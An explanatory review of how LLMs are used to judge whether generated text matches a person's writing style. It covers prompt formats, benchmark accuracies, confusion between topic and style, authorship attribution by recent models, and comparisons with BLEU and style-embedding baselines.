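# LLM judges of writing style: biases, reliability and leakage from user history

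## What an LLM style judge sees and decides

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can draft text in a particular person's style, a task researchers call style personalisation. Style here means how someone writes (word choice, sentence structure, punctuation, tone) rather than what they write about. To check whether a draft matches the person's style, researchers often prompt a second language model, called an LLM judge, to evaluate it.

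Gmail's "Help me write" feature, an everyday example, drafts a whole message from a short prompt. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to Google, the system learns a user's style, usual greetings and sign-offs from past emails. Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) describes drafts that also include relevant details from the user's Gmail and Drive.

Suppose a user called Dan writes short emails in lower case. His colleague Priya asks to move a budget meeting, and Dan would have replied "friday's fine, will bring the new numbers. cheers d". The system drafts "Hi Priya, Friday works for me. I'll bring the updated figures. Cheers, Dan". A researcher gives an LLM judge ten of Dan's old emails and the draft, and asks whether the draft sounds like Dan. The judge answers yes, but that answer doesn't show why. The judge may have relied on the word "Cheers", or on a shared topic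 if the old emails were also about budgets, or it may have said yes because the draft was clear and polite.

### Forms of judging

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of LLM judges and described three forms. The judge can choose between two answers, score a single answer, or grade with a reference solution. The number of comparisons grows quickly when the judge chooses between pairs, since ten systems make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. Scoring answers singly takes fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the judge model changes.

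In *Automated Evaluation of Personalized Text Generation using Large Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) preferred to have the judge compare two texts for personal style instead of rating one. They reasoned that it is much easier to decide which of two texts is more personalised than how personalised one text is. They ran every comparison an even number of times and swapped the order of the texts in half the runs, because a judge may favour whichever text comes first.

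A pairwise prompt for Dan's case might read:

> Here are five emails by one person, followed by two draft replies, A and B. Which draft is closer to the way this person writes? Consider vocabulary, sentence length, punctuation and tone. Ignore the topic, and ignore which draft is better written. Answer A, B or "neither".

Real prompts are not much longer. The prompt in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (Jangra, Sarrafzadeh et al., 2025) lists tone, vocabulary, pronouns, quotation style and dialect as things to consider, and allows four answers: A, B, both or none. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, often answered "both" or "none". Allowing only A or B raised its accuracy from 0.38 to 0.51, but random guessing between two options would score about 0.50, so the model had mostly switched from abstaining to guessing.

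Score prompts usually include a rubric. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) has the judge rate from 1 to 5 how well a response fits a described style, such as warm and humorous, and tells it to disregard factual correctness. In a paper on copyright, *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) split style into parts such as lexical complexity. For each part, the judge ignores meaning and picks one of five verbal grades of similarity. A weighted scheme then combines the grades.

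Another approach replaces the overall impression with a checklist. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had the judge, GLM-4 32B, read ten blog posts by an author and write five yes/no questions about that author's style. For Dan, one might be "Does the text avoid capital letters?" In a separate call, the judge answered the five questions about a generated text and gave evidence for each answer. The trait match rate is the share of yes answers. In another call, the judge compared the generated text with a real post and decided whether the same person could have written both. The same-author rate is the share of yes answers across many such pairs. Sawant separated the calls after finding that the broad authorship question shifted the trait answers when both were in one prompt.

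### Style, content and quality

A verdict that a draft is "more like Dan" can mix closeness to Dan's style, overlap with the content of his emails, and general quality. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these by controlling what the judge sees. To assess quality, the judge sees only two texts and picks the more fluent and cohesive one. To assess relevance, it also sees the task. To assess personalisation, it sees examples of the user's writing and picks the text that the same author more likely wrote. The separation is only partial because their definition of personalisation includes the user's opinions as well as vocabulary and tone, so a draft can score on it by repeating a view the user holds.

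*ExPerT* (Salemi, Killingback and Zamani, 2025) has the judge assess content and style separately. The method splits a generated text and the user's real text into individual points, matches them, and then checks whether each matched pair agrees in content and whether it agrees in style. With Gemma 2 27B as the judge, the content answers alone matched people's choices more often (0.71) than the style answers alone (0.62). The people were told to weigh both, so this doesn't prove that they neglected style. It does show that a judge asked about overall resemblance could reach 0.71 agreement with people while considering only content.

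A judge that rewards polish would mark down some edits that make a text sound more like its writer. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited machine drafts of wedding vows, apologies and similar personal texts until the drafts sounded like them. Some edits introduced apparent typos and odd punctuation, and these edits brought the drafts measurably closer to the participants' unaided writing. The same problem arises with literary style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes a model whose vocabulary became ribald and somewhat profane after training on one novelist's complete works, which fit that novelist's style.

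People, too, answer differently depending on which of these they have in mind. Jangra and colleagues showed annotators pairs of generated texts and asked which covered the requested content better, which better matched a sample of the author's writing, and which they would actually use. Agreement was 0.78 on content, 0.64 on style and 0.40 on usefulness. (The content question had four possible answers and the others five, so the figures are not strictly comparable.)

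A judge told to ignore content still has that content in its input, so researchers can do better by holding content fixed. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, summarised a real text by an author and had a model write a new text from the summary, using five other samples by that author as a guide to style. The two texts then have the same content, so comparing them is mostly a comparison of style.

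"The user's style" is also ambiguous. It can mean the way the user writes, or the kind of writing they like to read or would be happy to send. *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) compared workplace replies based on an AI-inferred profile of a participant with generic replies and with replies based on the participant's self-description. Participants generally preferred replies that sounded like them, but one favoured the self-described version because it suited their role as a leader. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had a system infer preferences from how people edited summaries for children or for busy managers. Such edits show what a person thinks suits an audience, which can differ from how they usually write.

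Baumler and colleagues found a similar gap even when participants were aiming for their own voice. Participants' sense of how well a text captured their style correlated only weakly with a computed measure of style similarity (r = 0.244, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The participants may have missed traces of machine phrasing, or the measure may have counted features they do not care about. Showing that a judge predicts user satisfaction takes different evidence from showing that it detects imitation.

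### What the judge receives

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied only what the judge was shown on seven public benchmarks. Across three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold, this material made more difference than the choice of judge. The tasks included instruction following and question answering, not personal style, but a style judge depends on its input at least as much because it cannot tell from the draft alone how Dan writes.

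A judge that sees only the candidate text can assess its fluency or guess whether a machine wrote it. *Small Is Enough* (2026) used five such judges, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, to rate rewritten paragraphs from 0 (completely human) to 10 (completely AI-generated). The paper states that these ratings do not measure similarity to the user's writing, so a draft can be rated human without sounding like the user.

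A reference text is one the user actually wrote for the task, such as the reply Dan sent. It lets the judge compare two treatments of the same occasion, and it is a small sample of Dan's habits. It also contains facts, so a draft that mentions the new numbers will resemble it more for reasons unrelated to style. Salemi and colleagues still favour references, arguing that without one the evaluation may be a guess at the user's preferences. Wang and colleagues (2023) raise the practical objection that users cannot write their own version of every text a system drafts for them.

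User history, meaning the user's earlier texts or conversations, is easier to obtain. From ten emails, a judge can infer which habits recur, but it can also pick up names, projects and opinions. Habits also vary with the occasion. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) gives the example of an email and a cover letter. A judge that sees the wrong part of Dan's history, such as casual emails when the draft is a cover letter, may fault the draft for being suitably formal.

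The last option is a summary of the user's style or a persona (a short description of the user as a person). Microsoft's *Ask Copilot to make email drafts sound like you* has users write such a summary themselves, by thinking about how they usually write and entering those habits as standing instructions. A judge can check the draft against this summary, but it cannot check for habits the summary leaves out. If Dan describes the emails he wishes he wrote, the judge will compare the draft with that description.

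An LLM judge can score the same draft very differently depending on whether it compares the draft with a reference text or with the author's past writing, so a score means little unless the reader knows which was used. In an email test from the *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025), with 27 writing tasks by 19 authors, Gemma-3-27B gave one system's drafts an average of 0.450 against the authors' real emails and 0.691 against their past emails. Qwen3-32B's average for the same drafts rose from 0.333 to 0.597. All three judges in the test ranked a second, refined system higher under both conditions, though Gemma's margin shrank from 0.020 to 0.002.

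### Attribution, verification and computed scores

Asking "does this sound like Dan?" resembles two older tasks in the study of authorship. Authorship attribution means choosing a text's author from a set of candidates, such as deciding whether Dan, Priya or Tom wrote an email. Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author. Attribution can succeed by elimination. If Priya and Tom write in full formal sentences, any scruffy email goes to Dan, however little it resembles his. Verification has no other candidates to eliminate, so somebody has to decide how much similarity is enough.

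Papers use the term "attribution" loosely. Wang and colleagues call their 2023 method attribution, but the function they define returns a yes or no for one text and one author, which is closer to verification. In Jangra and colleagues' attribution test, the task is to choose which of two texts by different authors matches a third sample text.

Computed measures score a draft without using a model as the judge. The simplest count shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU takes the share of a draft's n-grams that also occur in the reference, usually for runs of one to four words, and penalises drafts that are too short. If Dan's real reply is the reference and capitals and punctuation are ignored, the stiff draft "Friday is fine. I will bring the new numbers." shares six of its nine words and four of its eight word pairs. A reply that Dan could easily have written, "yep ok,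 got the latest spreadsheet here. ta d", shares two of nine words and no pairs. ROUGE, a related family of scores, puts more weight on how much of the reference the draft covers, and would rank the two replies in the same order.

A style embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Researchers train the model that produces it on texts by many authors, so that texts by the same author get similar embeddings and texts by different authors get dissimilar ones. LUAR, which was trained on Reddit posts, is a common choice. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their vector lengths. If one of Dan's emails had the embedding (3, 4) and a draft had (4, 3), the result would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A draft at (4, −3) would score 0. Real embeddings contain many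 more numbers.

To test whether such a score can tell authors apart, researchers often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the chance that a random same-author pair scores higher than a random different-author pair. Suppose two same-author pairs score 0.8 and 0.6, and two different-author pairs score 0.7 and 0.3. The same-author pair scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and Sawant measured only 0.54 on real blog posts for a comparison of weighted word counts. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUC does not mean that the same-author texts are very similar.

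### Why researchers turned to judges

Salemi and colleagues hold that only the user can reliably assess personalised text, but that bringing the same people back for study after study is not feasible. The standard substitutes were overlap scores such as BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L, which performed poorly when people chose between two generated texts with the user's real text in view. BLEU and METEOR agreed with the majority choice 47% of the time and ROUGE-L 50%, about the rate expected by chance. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by keeping only cases where at least one measure disagreed with the others, and the people choosing were not the users themselves. Gröner and Chiou instead asked the people who were editing the texts, whose ratings of a summary's suitability correlated at only −0.32 with the amount of editing they went on to do, and at 0.37 with BERTScore, a measure of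 similarity in meaning.

Overlap scores can still be useful. In tests by Jangra and colleagues, which used longer reference and candidate texts than the single sentences of earlier work on style, BLEU beat style embeddings and five of the seven LLM judges. But LLM judges were already widely used by then, and much of the confidence in them comes from one result.

Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. On the first turn of their test conversations, excluding ties, GPT-4 matched human experts in 85% of votes, while the experts matched one another in 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, against a chance level of 33%. These are good results, but they measure general preference between chatbot answers to 80 questions on subjects from mathematics to travel writing. The study did not test whether GPT-4 could recognise a writer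 from samples of their prose. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that they combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single preference.

Papers still cite the figure to justify using LLMs as style judges. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) cites it to support using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash to assess stylistic fidelity. Scharrenberg and Sun cite it as evidence about "multi-dimensional response evaluation", although it measures only a single overall preference. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) is more careful, noting that the 2023 studies do not directly establish whether smaller models running on local machines judge as reliably.

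## How accurately judges recognise a writer

A judge of style should at least be able to tell one person's writing from another's. Jangra and colleagues built a benchmark of 636 examples to test this. Each example has a reference text by one person and two candidate texts, and the judge picks the candidate closer in style to the reference. The examples cover eight genres: short stories, song lyrics, news reports, corporate emails, scientific abstracts, blogs, food reviews and Reddit posts.

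The benchmark has three tests, which differ in where the candidates come from. In the genre test, one candidate is by the author of the reference text and the other is by a different person writing in a different genre. If the reference were an email by Dan, the judge might choose between another of his emails and a stranger's song lyrics. In the author test, both candidates are in the same genre, so the judge might choose between another of Dan's emails and one by Tom.

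In the draft test, GPT-4o wrote both candidates. The researchers gave it a text that the author really wrote and had it reconstruct a request that could have produced that text. GPT-4o then answered the request twice, once with another sample of the author's writing to imitate and once without. The judge compared both drafts with the author's real text and was correct if it picked the one written with the sample. This test is the most useful one for personalisation research, where the usual question is which of two drafts for the same request sounds more like the user.

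The table gives the share of correct answers for seven LLM judges, BLEU, and two style embeddings (Wegmann and StyleDistance). Guessing between the two candidates would score 0.5.

| Measure | Genre test | Author test | Draft test |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 0.961 | 0.807 | 0.678 |
| o4-mini | 0.917 | 0.750 | 0.597 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.693 | 0.679 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.689 | 0.608 | 0.525 |
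| Mistral-24B | 0.478 | 0.453 | 0.470 |
| Ministral-3B | 0.285 | 0.272 | 0.417 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.157 | 0.263 | 0.418 |
| BLEU | 0.869 | 0.700 | 0.631 |
| Wegmann | 0.910 | 0.670 | 0.558 |
| StyleDistance | 0.926 | 0.665 | 0.575 |

OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was the best single measure in every test, but its accuracy fell from 0.961 to 0.807 when genre no longer revealed the answer, and to 0.678 on drafts. Its lead over BLEU was statistically reliable in the genre and author tests, but only 0.047 in the draft test, which could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Counting shared word sequences, as BLEU does, would therefore have worked about as well for comparing drafts. GPT-4o may have seen the source texts, which predate its training cutoff, and repeated phrases from them, which could have raised BLEU's accuracy.

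### Why drafts are hard to tell apart

The two drafts answer the same request and come from the same model, so they share most of their content and all of the model's habits. In the draft test, the Wegmann embedding put the right candidate closer to the reference by an average of only 0.05 in cosine similarity, compared with 0.69 in the genre test and 0.19 in the author test. The standard deviation in the draft test was 0.25, so the generic draft often came out closer.

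The answer key is also flawed, because it counts the draft GPT-4o wrote with a sample as the right one, whether or not GPT-4o made any use of the sample. Jangra and colleagues acknowledge this, and when they read the drafts they found that GPT-4o had often failed to reproduce ellipses, unusual capitalisation and niche slang. If both drafts are equally generic, even a perfect judge can only guess. If GPT-4o produced a recognisable imitation in only 36% of pairs, a perfect judge would pick the right draft in those pairs, guess in the rest and average 0.68 (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), which is gpt-4.1's score to two decimal places. Nobody knows the true percentage, so gpt-4.1's 0.678 can't be treated as a measure of the judge's ability alone.

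More recent models still have difficulty imitating individual writers. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.2, Claude Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and other models wrote reviews in the style of 100 people, with six real reviews by each person for comparison. The imitations were often not close to the target author's own reviews in LUAR's embedding space.

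People found the drafts hard to tell apart too. The benchmark's annotators reached the 0.64 agreement on style mentioned earlier, but their most common answer was that the personalised and generic drafts both matched the author's sample. Out of 396 pairs, the three annotators chose a single draft only 91, 35 and 43 times. On the few pairs where they did choose, gpt-4.1 hardly agreed with them, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.078, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. ROUGE-L had the highest alpha of any single measure, at 0.103. The annotators had not written the texts, so their choices are weak evidence about what the real authors would have said.

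### Abstentions, prompts and ensembles

Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.157 on the genre test, far worse than a coin toss, although this was the easiest test and the one where the texts differed most. The researchers counted the answers "both" and "none" as failures, and small models gave these answers much more often than large ones. Outright wrong choices were rarest in the genre test, so Llama's low score must come mostly from answering "both" or "none", which it did more often there than in any other test.

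As the previous section described, removing the two extra options brought Llama up to about the level of guessing. Other changes to the prompt moved its score as much without making it a better judge. When Jangra and colleagues kept all four options but asked for the answer in a machine-readable format, Llama's average fell from 0.379 to 0.288. They also tried automatic prompt optimisation, in which a model rewrites the prompt after reading criticism of the mistakes made on a small set of examples. This raised Llama's average to 0.472 with the original prompt and 0.471 with the machine-readable one, but barely changed it with the two-option prompt, where it went from 0.510 to 0.506.

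Even these figures are uncertain. Llama averages 0.279 with the original prompt in the main results, but 0.379 with the same prompt in the prompt test. The prompt test left out 64 of the 636 examples, which could not have increased the number of correct answers. Yet in the genre test, Llama's score rose from 0.157 of 636 examples, or about 100 correct answers, to 0.279 of 572, or about 160. Something else must have changed between the two runs.

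Combining measures helped most where the individual measures were weak. A majority vote of BLEU, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and the two style embeddings scored 0.682 in the draft test, matching gpt-4.1 without using an LLM judge. Voting works because the measures make different mistakes. ROUGE-1 and StyleDistance had the same average accuracy (0.722) but disagreed on 35% of the pairs in the author test, whereas ROUGE-1 and BLEU, which both count shared words, disagreed on 22%.

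Adding weaker measures to gpt-4.1 barely improved the results. The best combination (gpt-4.1, BLEU, ROUGE-1 and StyleDistance, weighted by accuracy) averaged 0.821 over the three tests, against 0.815 for gpt-4.1 alone, a difference within the noise. The weights came from performance on the test examples themselves, so even that small gain is an optimistic estimate. The combination also did little better than guessing on corporate emails and Reddit posts in both the author test and the draft test. The researchers attributed this to short texts and, for the emails, to a uniform corporate style and overlapping content. A judge of Dan's emails would face the same difficulties.

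### Telling the author from a model

A judge may do better when one of the candidates is the author's real text. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) used 600 passages of 500 words from six genres. It paired the true continuation of each passage once with a continuation by GPT-4o and once with one by Llama-70B-Instruct, which made 1,200 pairs. GPT-4o judged which continuation in each pair was by the original author. The Wegmann embedding did the same task by choosing the continuation more similar to the opening passage.

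| Genre | GPT-4o judge, GPT-4o text | Embedding, GPT-4o text | GPT-4o judge, Llama text | Embedding, Llama text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 0.96 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Academic | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Blogs | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| TV and film scripts | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| News | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Speech | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All | 0.677 | 0.815 | 0.847 | 0.805 |

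The results by genre are more informative than the totals. Abbas suggests that the judge relies on narrative and argument, which help in fiction and academic prose, while the embedding picks up markers of spoken language. But the fiction score may overstate the judge's ability to recognise style. Those passages come from public-domain novels and stories on Project Gutenberg, which may well have been in GPT-4o's training data, so the model could be recalling how a novel continues instead of recognising its style.

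On podcast transcripts, the judge mistook GPT-4o's continuation for the speaker's own words in 67 out of 100 cases. Random guessing would have produced about 50 such mistakes, so the judge was relying on a cue that favoured the wrong text. In one example, it chose GPT-4o's polished, rhetorical version over the real speaker's loose talk about dancers who want to get good at something.

GPT-4o was 17 points less accurate on its own text than on Llama's. Abbas suggests that this may be self-preference, with the judge mistaking its own writing for a person's. The embedding results give this idea some support. The embedding scored almost the same on both generators (0.815 and 0.805), so by that measure GPT-4o's continuations were no closer to the human writers' style than Llama's. But the embedding and the judge evidently use different cues, since they had opposite results on fiction and speech.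 GPT-4o may simply have written more coherent continuations than Llama, which would make the task harder for any judge that relies on coherence.

Abbas used only one judge, so the result shows that GPT-4o does worse on its own text but not why. Having a second judge, such as Llama-70B, judge the same pairs could separate the two explanations. If Llama-70B did worse on Llama's text, that would point to self-preference. If it also did worse on GPT-4o's text, the task was probably just harder.

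### Finding where the author changes

Some tests give the judge no reference sample of anyone's writing. PAN, a long-running series of competitions in authorship analysis, has a task in which a system reads a text by several people and marks where the author changes. Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues (2025) gave this task to four LLMs in *Better Call Claude*, without training them for it. The models read Reddit discussions from the 2025 competition and had to decide whether the author changed between each pair of neighbouring sentences.

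The score is macro F1, which balances missed changes against false alarms and gives equal weight to "change" and "no change". Marking no changes at all scores 0.44, and placing three at random scores 0.49. On 250 sampled texts at each of three levels of difficulty, the results were:

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.864 | 0.841 | 0.658 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.682 | 0.661 | 0.561 |
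| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.633 | 0.608 | 0.526 |
| GPT-4o | 0.554 | 0.556 | 0.511 |

In the easy texts the topic changes when the author does, while the hard ones stay on a single topic and combine authors who write alike. GPT-4o scored close to random at every level, and Claude scored well above that even on the hard texts. On the 2024 texts, which mark changes of author between paragraphs, Claude scored 0.83 at the two easier levels and 0.618 at the hardest, ahead of four systems entered in the competition.

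The models had some help from the prompt, which told them to assume about three changes because Römisch and colleagues had found that this suited most of the texts. It also told them to disregard topic, although its opening lines described an expert who notices changes in "writing style, topic and especially in tone and sentiment". Claude's errors grew with the number of changes it marked, which suggests that it tended to mark too many.

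Reddit text may also make the task unusually easy. In *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, Sung, Li and colleagues (2026) compare Claude's 2025 scores with those of systems trained for the task. The best earlier system scored about the same as Claude on medium texts (0.822 against 0.818) and far higher on hard ones (0.829 against 0.661). But the same system scored only 0.633 and 0.735 on the medium and hard texts of the 2026 competition, which are fan fiction, despite having much more training data. Sung and colleagues suspect that systems learned to spot the transition words that link one Reddit comment to the next. They did not test Claude on the fan fiction, so it is unclear how much its Reddit scores depend on the same words.

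### Choosing among several authors

Small models do poorly when there are more candidates, and their accuracy depends on the information they are given about each one. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026) tested whether three small open models could identify which of ten bloggers had written a post. When the models were given only anonymous labels for the bloggers, the best of them was right 12% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The models also mostly named the same few bloggers.

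One writing sample per blogger raised the best accuracy to 43.3%, with Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing each sample with a short, model-written description of the blogger's style shortened the material by 78% but lowered the best accuracy to 33.3%. The most useful descriptions came from prompting for what set the writer apart, while prompting for linguistic features gave the worst results for two of the three models. Comparing the post directly with the samples using a style embedding gave 36.6% accuracy. This rose to 56.6% after the researchers narrowed the choice to two bloggers and selected which of the embedding's features to use.

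These percentages come from about 30 posts, so 33.3% is 10 correct answers, 43.3% is 13 and 56.6% is 17. The researchers got the 56.6% by trying several settings on the same posts, which tends to inflate a score. Model size probably matters more than any of this. Habib and colleagues cite the earlier work that supplied their test set. In that work, GPT-4 scored 84 on a measure similar to accuracy when it had writing samples and advice on linguistic features, while GPT-3.5 scored 31.

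### What newer models can do

All these judges are well behind the best models of late 2026. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave current models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no writing samples, no web access and no list of candidates. One set of texts was 15,136 anonymous reviews that had never been public, written for the machine-learning conference ICML 2020. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 for 48.8%, Gemini 4 Argon for 37.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol for 22.3%. On a subset of 2,000 reviews, giving Fable a list of 3,672 possible reviewers raised its accuracy from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score with the list was 84%, because some reviewers were missing from it.

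That is far harder than choosing between two candidates, but it tests memory of known writers rather than comparison with a sample. Each model rated its familiarity with each name from 0 to 3. Fable named 76% of the ICML reviewers it rated 3 and none of those it rated 0. Opus 5.5 identified none of the 91 stories by authors unfamiliar to it. This ability won't help a judge of Dan's emails if he has published little. If he is a prolific blogger, the judge may recognise him without consulting the sample, and a high score would then be weak evidence of how well it compares texts.

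The results show that figures for older judges go out of date quickly. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o told human prose from machine prose with 55% accuracy, and Fable 5.2 with 94%. Abbas's pairs are a different test, since the judge also sees the author's opening passage, but with a gain that large, a current judge might no longer mistake GPT-4o's polished podcast for a person talking.

Desai and colleagues also ran a test close to the draft test. Opus 5.5 wrote two Reddit comments in the style of each of 565 users, given only the username and the forum. It then tried to name the author of each comment without being told whom it had imitated. Of the 166 users it had a lot of information about and could identify from their real comments, it named 74 (45%) from at least one imitation. It named none of the 149 users it had no information about and could not identify from their real comments.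 So a recent model can produce an imitation that a judge recognises, at least when the same model, with the same information about the users, is both writer and judge. The imitations may also have copied the users' favourite subjects, which the test did not separate from style.

### Whether judges perceive style

The main reason for doubt is that the judges often succeed when the content contains clues. Fable identified the reviewer in 80% of the public peer reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of those that did not. Its answers about ICML reviews tended to be right when its explanations mentioned earlier research or technical reasoning, and wrong when they mentioned structure and layout. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that LLMs can pick a paper's author from a few specialists in the same field using signals that human reviewers miss. It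 attributes this to the models' ability to capture fine conceptual relationships, which belong to a paper's content more than to its style.

Desai and colleagues tested how much content contributes to recognition, using 34 recent papers on language technology. They gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name two researchers working on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases from the keywords and in 53% from the title and abstract. When it was given the full text and asked directly who wrote it, it succeeded in 76% of cases. Some of the 23-point gain over the title and abstract may come from style, but the full text also adds methods, references and arguments.

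Paraphrasing gives a better estimate of how much the wording matters. Gemini 4 Argon was told to rewrite texts to disguise the author's style but keep the meaning, and Argon and Opus 5.5 then tried to identify the authors. On 398 private reviews by six researchers, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. If the rewrites kept the content intact, most of the correct answers had depended on wording. Opus dropped from 16.8% to 10.4% on Reddit comments, but only from 34.7% to 31.4% on papers, where content alone gave nearly the same accuracy. How much a model relies on style apparently depends on the kind of text.

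Some recent judges also pick up very fine details when the content doesn't identify the writer. In another test by Desai and colleagues, 34 language models wrote stories, news articles and opinion pieces from shared briefs. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for at least 97% of the texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. Their explanations mentioned the spaces around Claude's dashes, the missing comma before "and" in GPT's lists, and Gemini's mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. GPT-6.1 Sol, also a leading model, named the right company for only 59%. But judges can learn a company's habits in training, because text by its models is all over the web, whereas Dan's habits may appear only in the ten emails in the prompt.

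Claude's results on the PAN texts are further evidence that it relied on style. The correlation between its marks for a new author and the similarity in meaning of neighbouring sentences was only −0.21 on easy texts and −0.10 on hard ones. If it had marked a new author whenever the subject changed, the correlation would have been much closer to −1. Römisch and colleagues conclude that recent LLMs may be more sensitive to pure style than earlier work had suggested. However, similarity between single sentences is a crude measure of topic, and it would also miss a change of tone or a transition word.

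A model's word probabilities may also contain information about style that its answers don't show. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to measure how well the style of one text carries over to another. In authorship verification, this method substantially outperformed prompting models of similar size for an answer. Some of the low scores of small judges may therefore result from how researchers question them, since a model that answers "both" may still assign different probabilities to the two texts.

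## How topic, polish and machine phrasing are mistaken for style

### Topic

Most people write about the same few things, so a shared topic is itself a clue to authorship. *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022) reports that, in a sample from 100 Reddit forums, 56% of comment pairs by the same person came from the same forum, compared with 1% of random pairs by different people. On an equal mix of these two kinds of pairs, a program that ignored the text and answered "same author" whenever both comments came from the same forum would be right nearly 78% of the time.

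To fix this, the researchers changed which texts the model has to tell apart. The model gets one comment and picks which of two others has the same author. The wrong answer comes from the same conversation as the first comment, while the right answer can come from anywhere in the sample. In Dan's case, the model might get his budget email and choose between his note about the office party and Priya's budget email. For comparison, the researchers also trained some models with wrong answers from the same forum and others with random ones. They tested each model on all three kinds, where guessing would score 0.5.

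| Wrong answers in training | Test: random | Test: same forum | Test: same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Same forum | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Same conversation | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The model trained on random wrong answers scores best when topic helps identify the right answer, but it loses 18 points when topic doesn't help. The model trained on wrong answers from the same conversation barely changes. The Wegmann embedding in the tests above was trained this way. The conversation test is stricter than it needs to be, because every wrong answer shares a conversation with the first comment but only 27% of the right answers do. A judge that only matched topics would therefore score well below 0.5.

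Reddit threads are only a rough stand-in for topic. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) controlled content exactly by using English translations of the Bible, which put the same passages into different words. They trained a classifier, RoBERTa-large, to tell two translations apart, and varied how many passages the translations shared. They measured this overlap as α = 1 − I(C;S)/H(S), where H(S) is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from and I(C;S) is how much knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. With two equally common translations, H(S) is one bit. If 40% of each translation's passages also appear in the other, knowing the passage removes 0.6 bits of uncertainty on average, so α is 0.4.

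At α = 0, each passage appears in only one translation, so a classifier can identify the translation from content alone. A classifier trained on such data scored 94.9% on similar data but 55.3%, barely above chance, when both translations covered the same passages. A classifier trained with full overlap scored about 87% on both. The model that had learned less about style therefore scored higher on the test without shared passages. Training with partial overlap raised accuracy on the fully shared passages to 75.5% at α = 0.4 and 81.8% at α = 0.6.

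Unlike these classifiers, an LLM judge has not trained on the benchmark's own pairs. But it can still use a shared topic as a cue, and prompted models lose accuracy when that cue stops helping. Miralles-González and colleagues compared several methods on PAN's Reddit texts from 2023 and 2024, whose harder tasks control for topic. One method, PromptAV, uses a prompt that asks for an analysis of stylistic features before the verdict. With Mistral 24B as the judge, its F1 score fell from 67 on the easiest task to 54 on the hardest in 2023, and from 62 to 54 in 2024. LUAR's score fell by about 18 points in both years. The Wegmann embedding's score fell by only about 5, and it beat LUAR on both of the hardest tasks.

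Some of these losses may be unrelated to topic, since the hardest texts also combine authors who write alike. On the full 2025 validation set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.195 lower on hard texts than on easy ones. Römisch and colleagues also trained a classifier built on StyleDistance, an embedding designed to separate style from topic, and its score fell by almost the same amount, from 0.923 to 0.724. If Claude had relied on topic far more than the classifier did, its score should have fallen more, although the classifier may also have learned topic cues during training. Together with the weak link between Claude's answers and changes of meaning, this is decent evidence that recent LLMs respond to style, though they may still use topic too. Running the same-conversation test on a current judge would give more direct evidence, and would need only texts labelled by author and thread.

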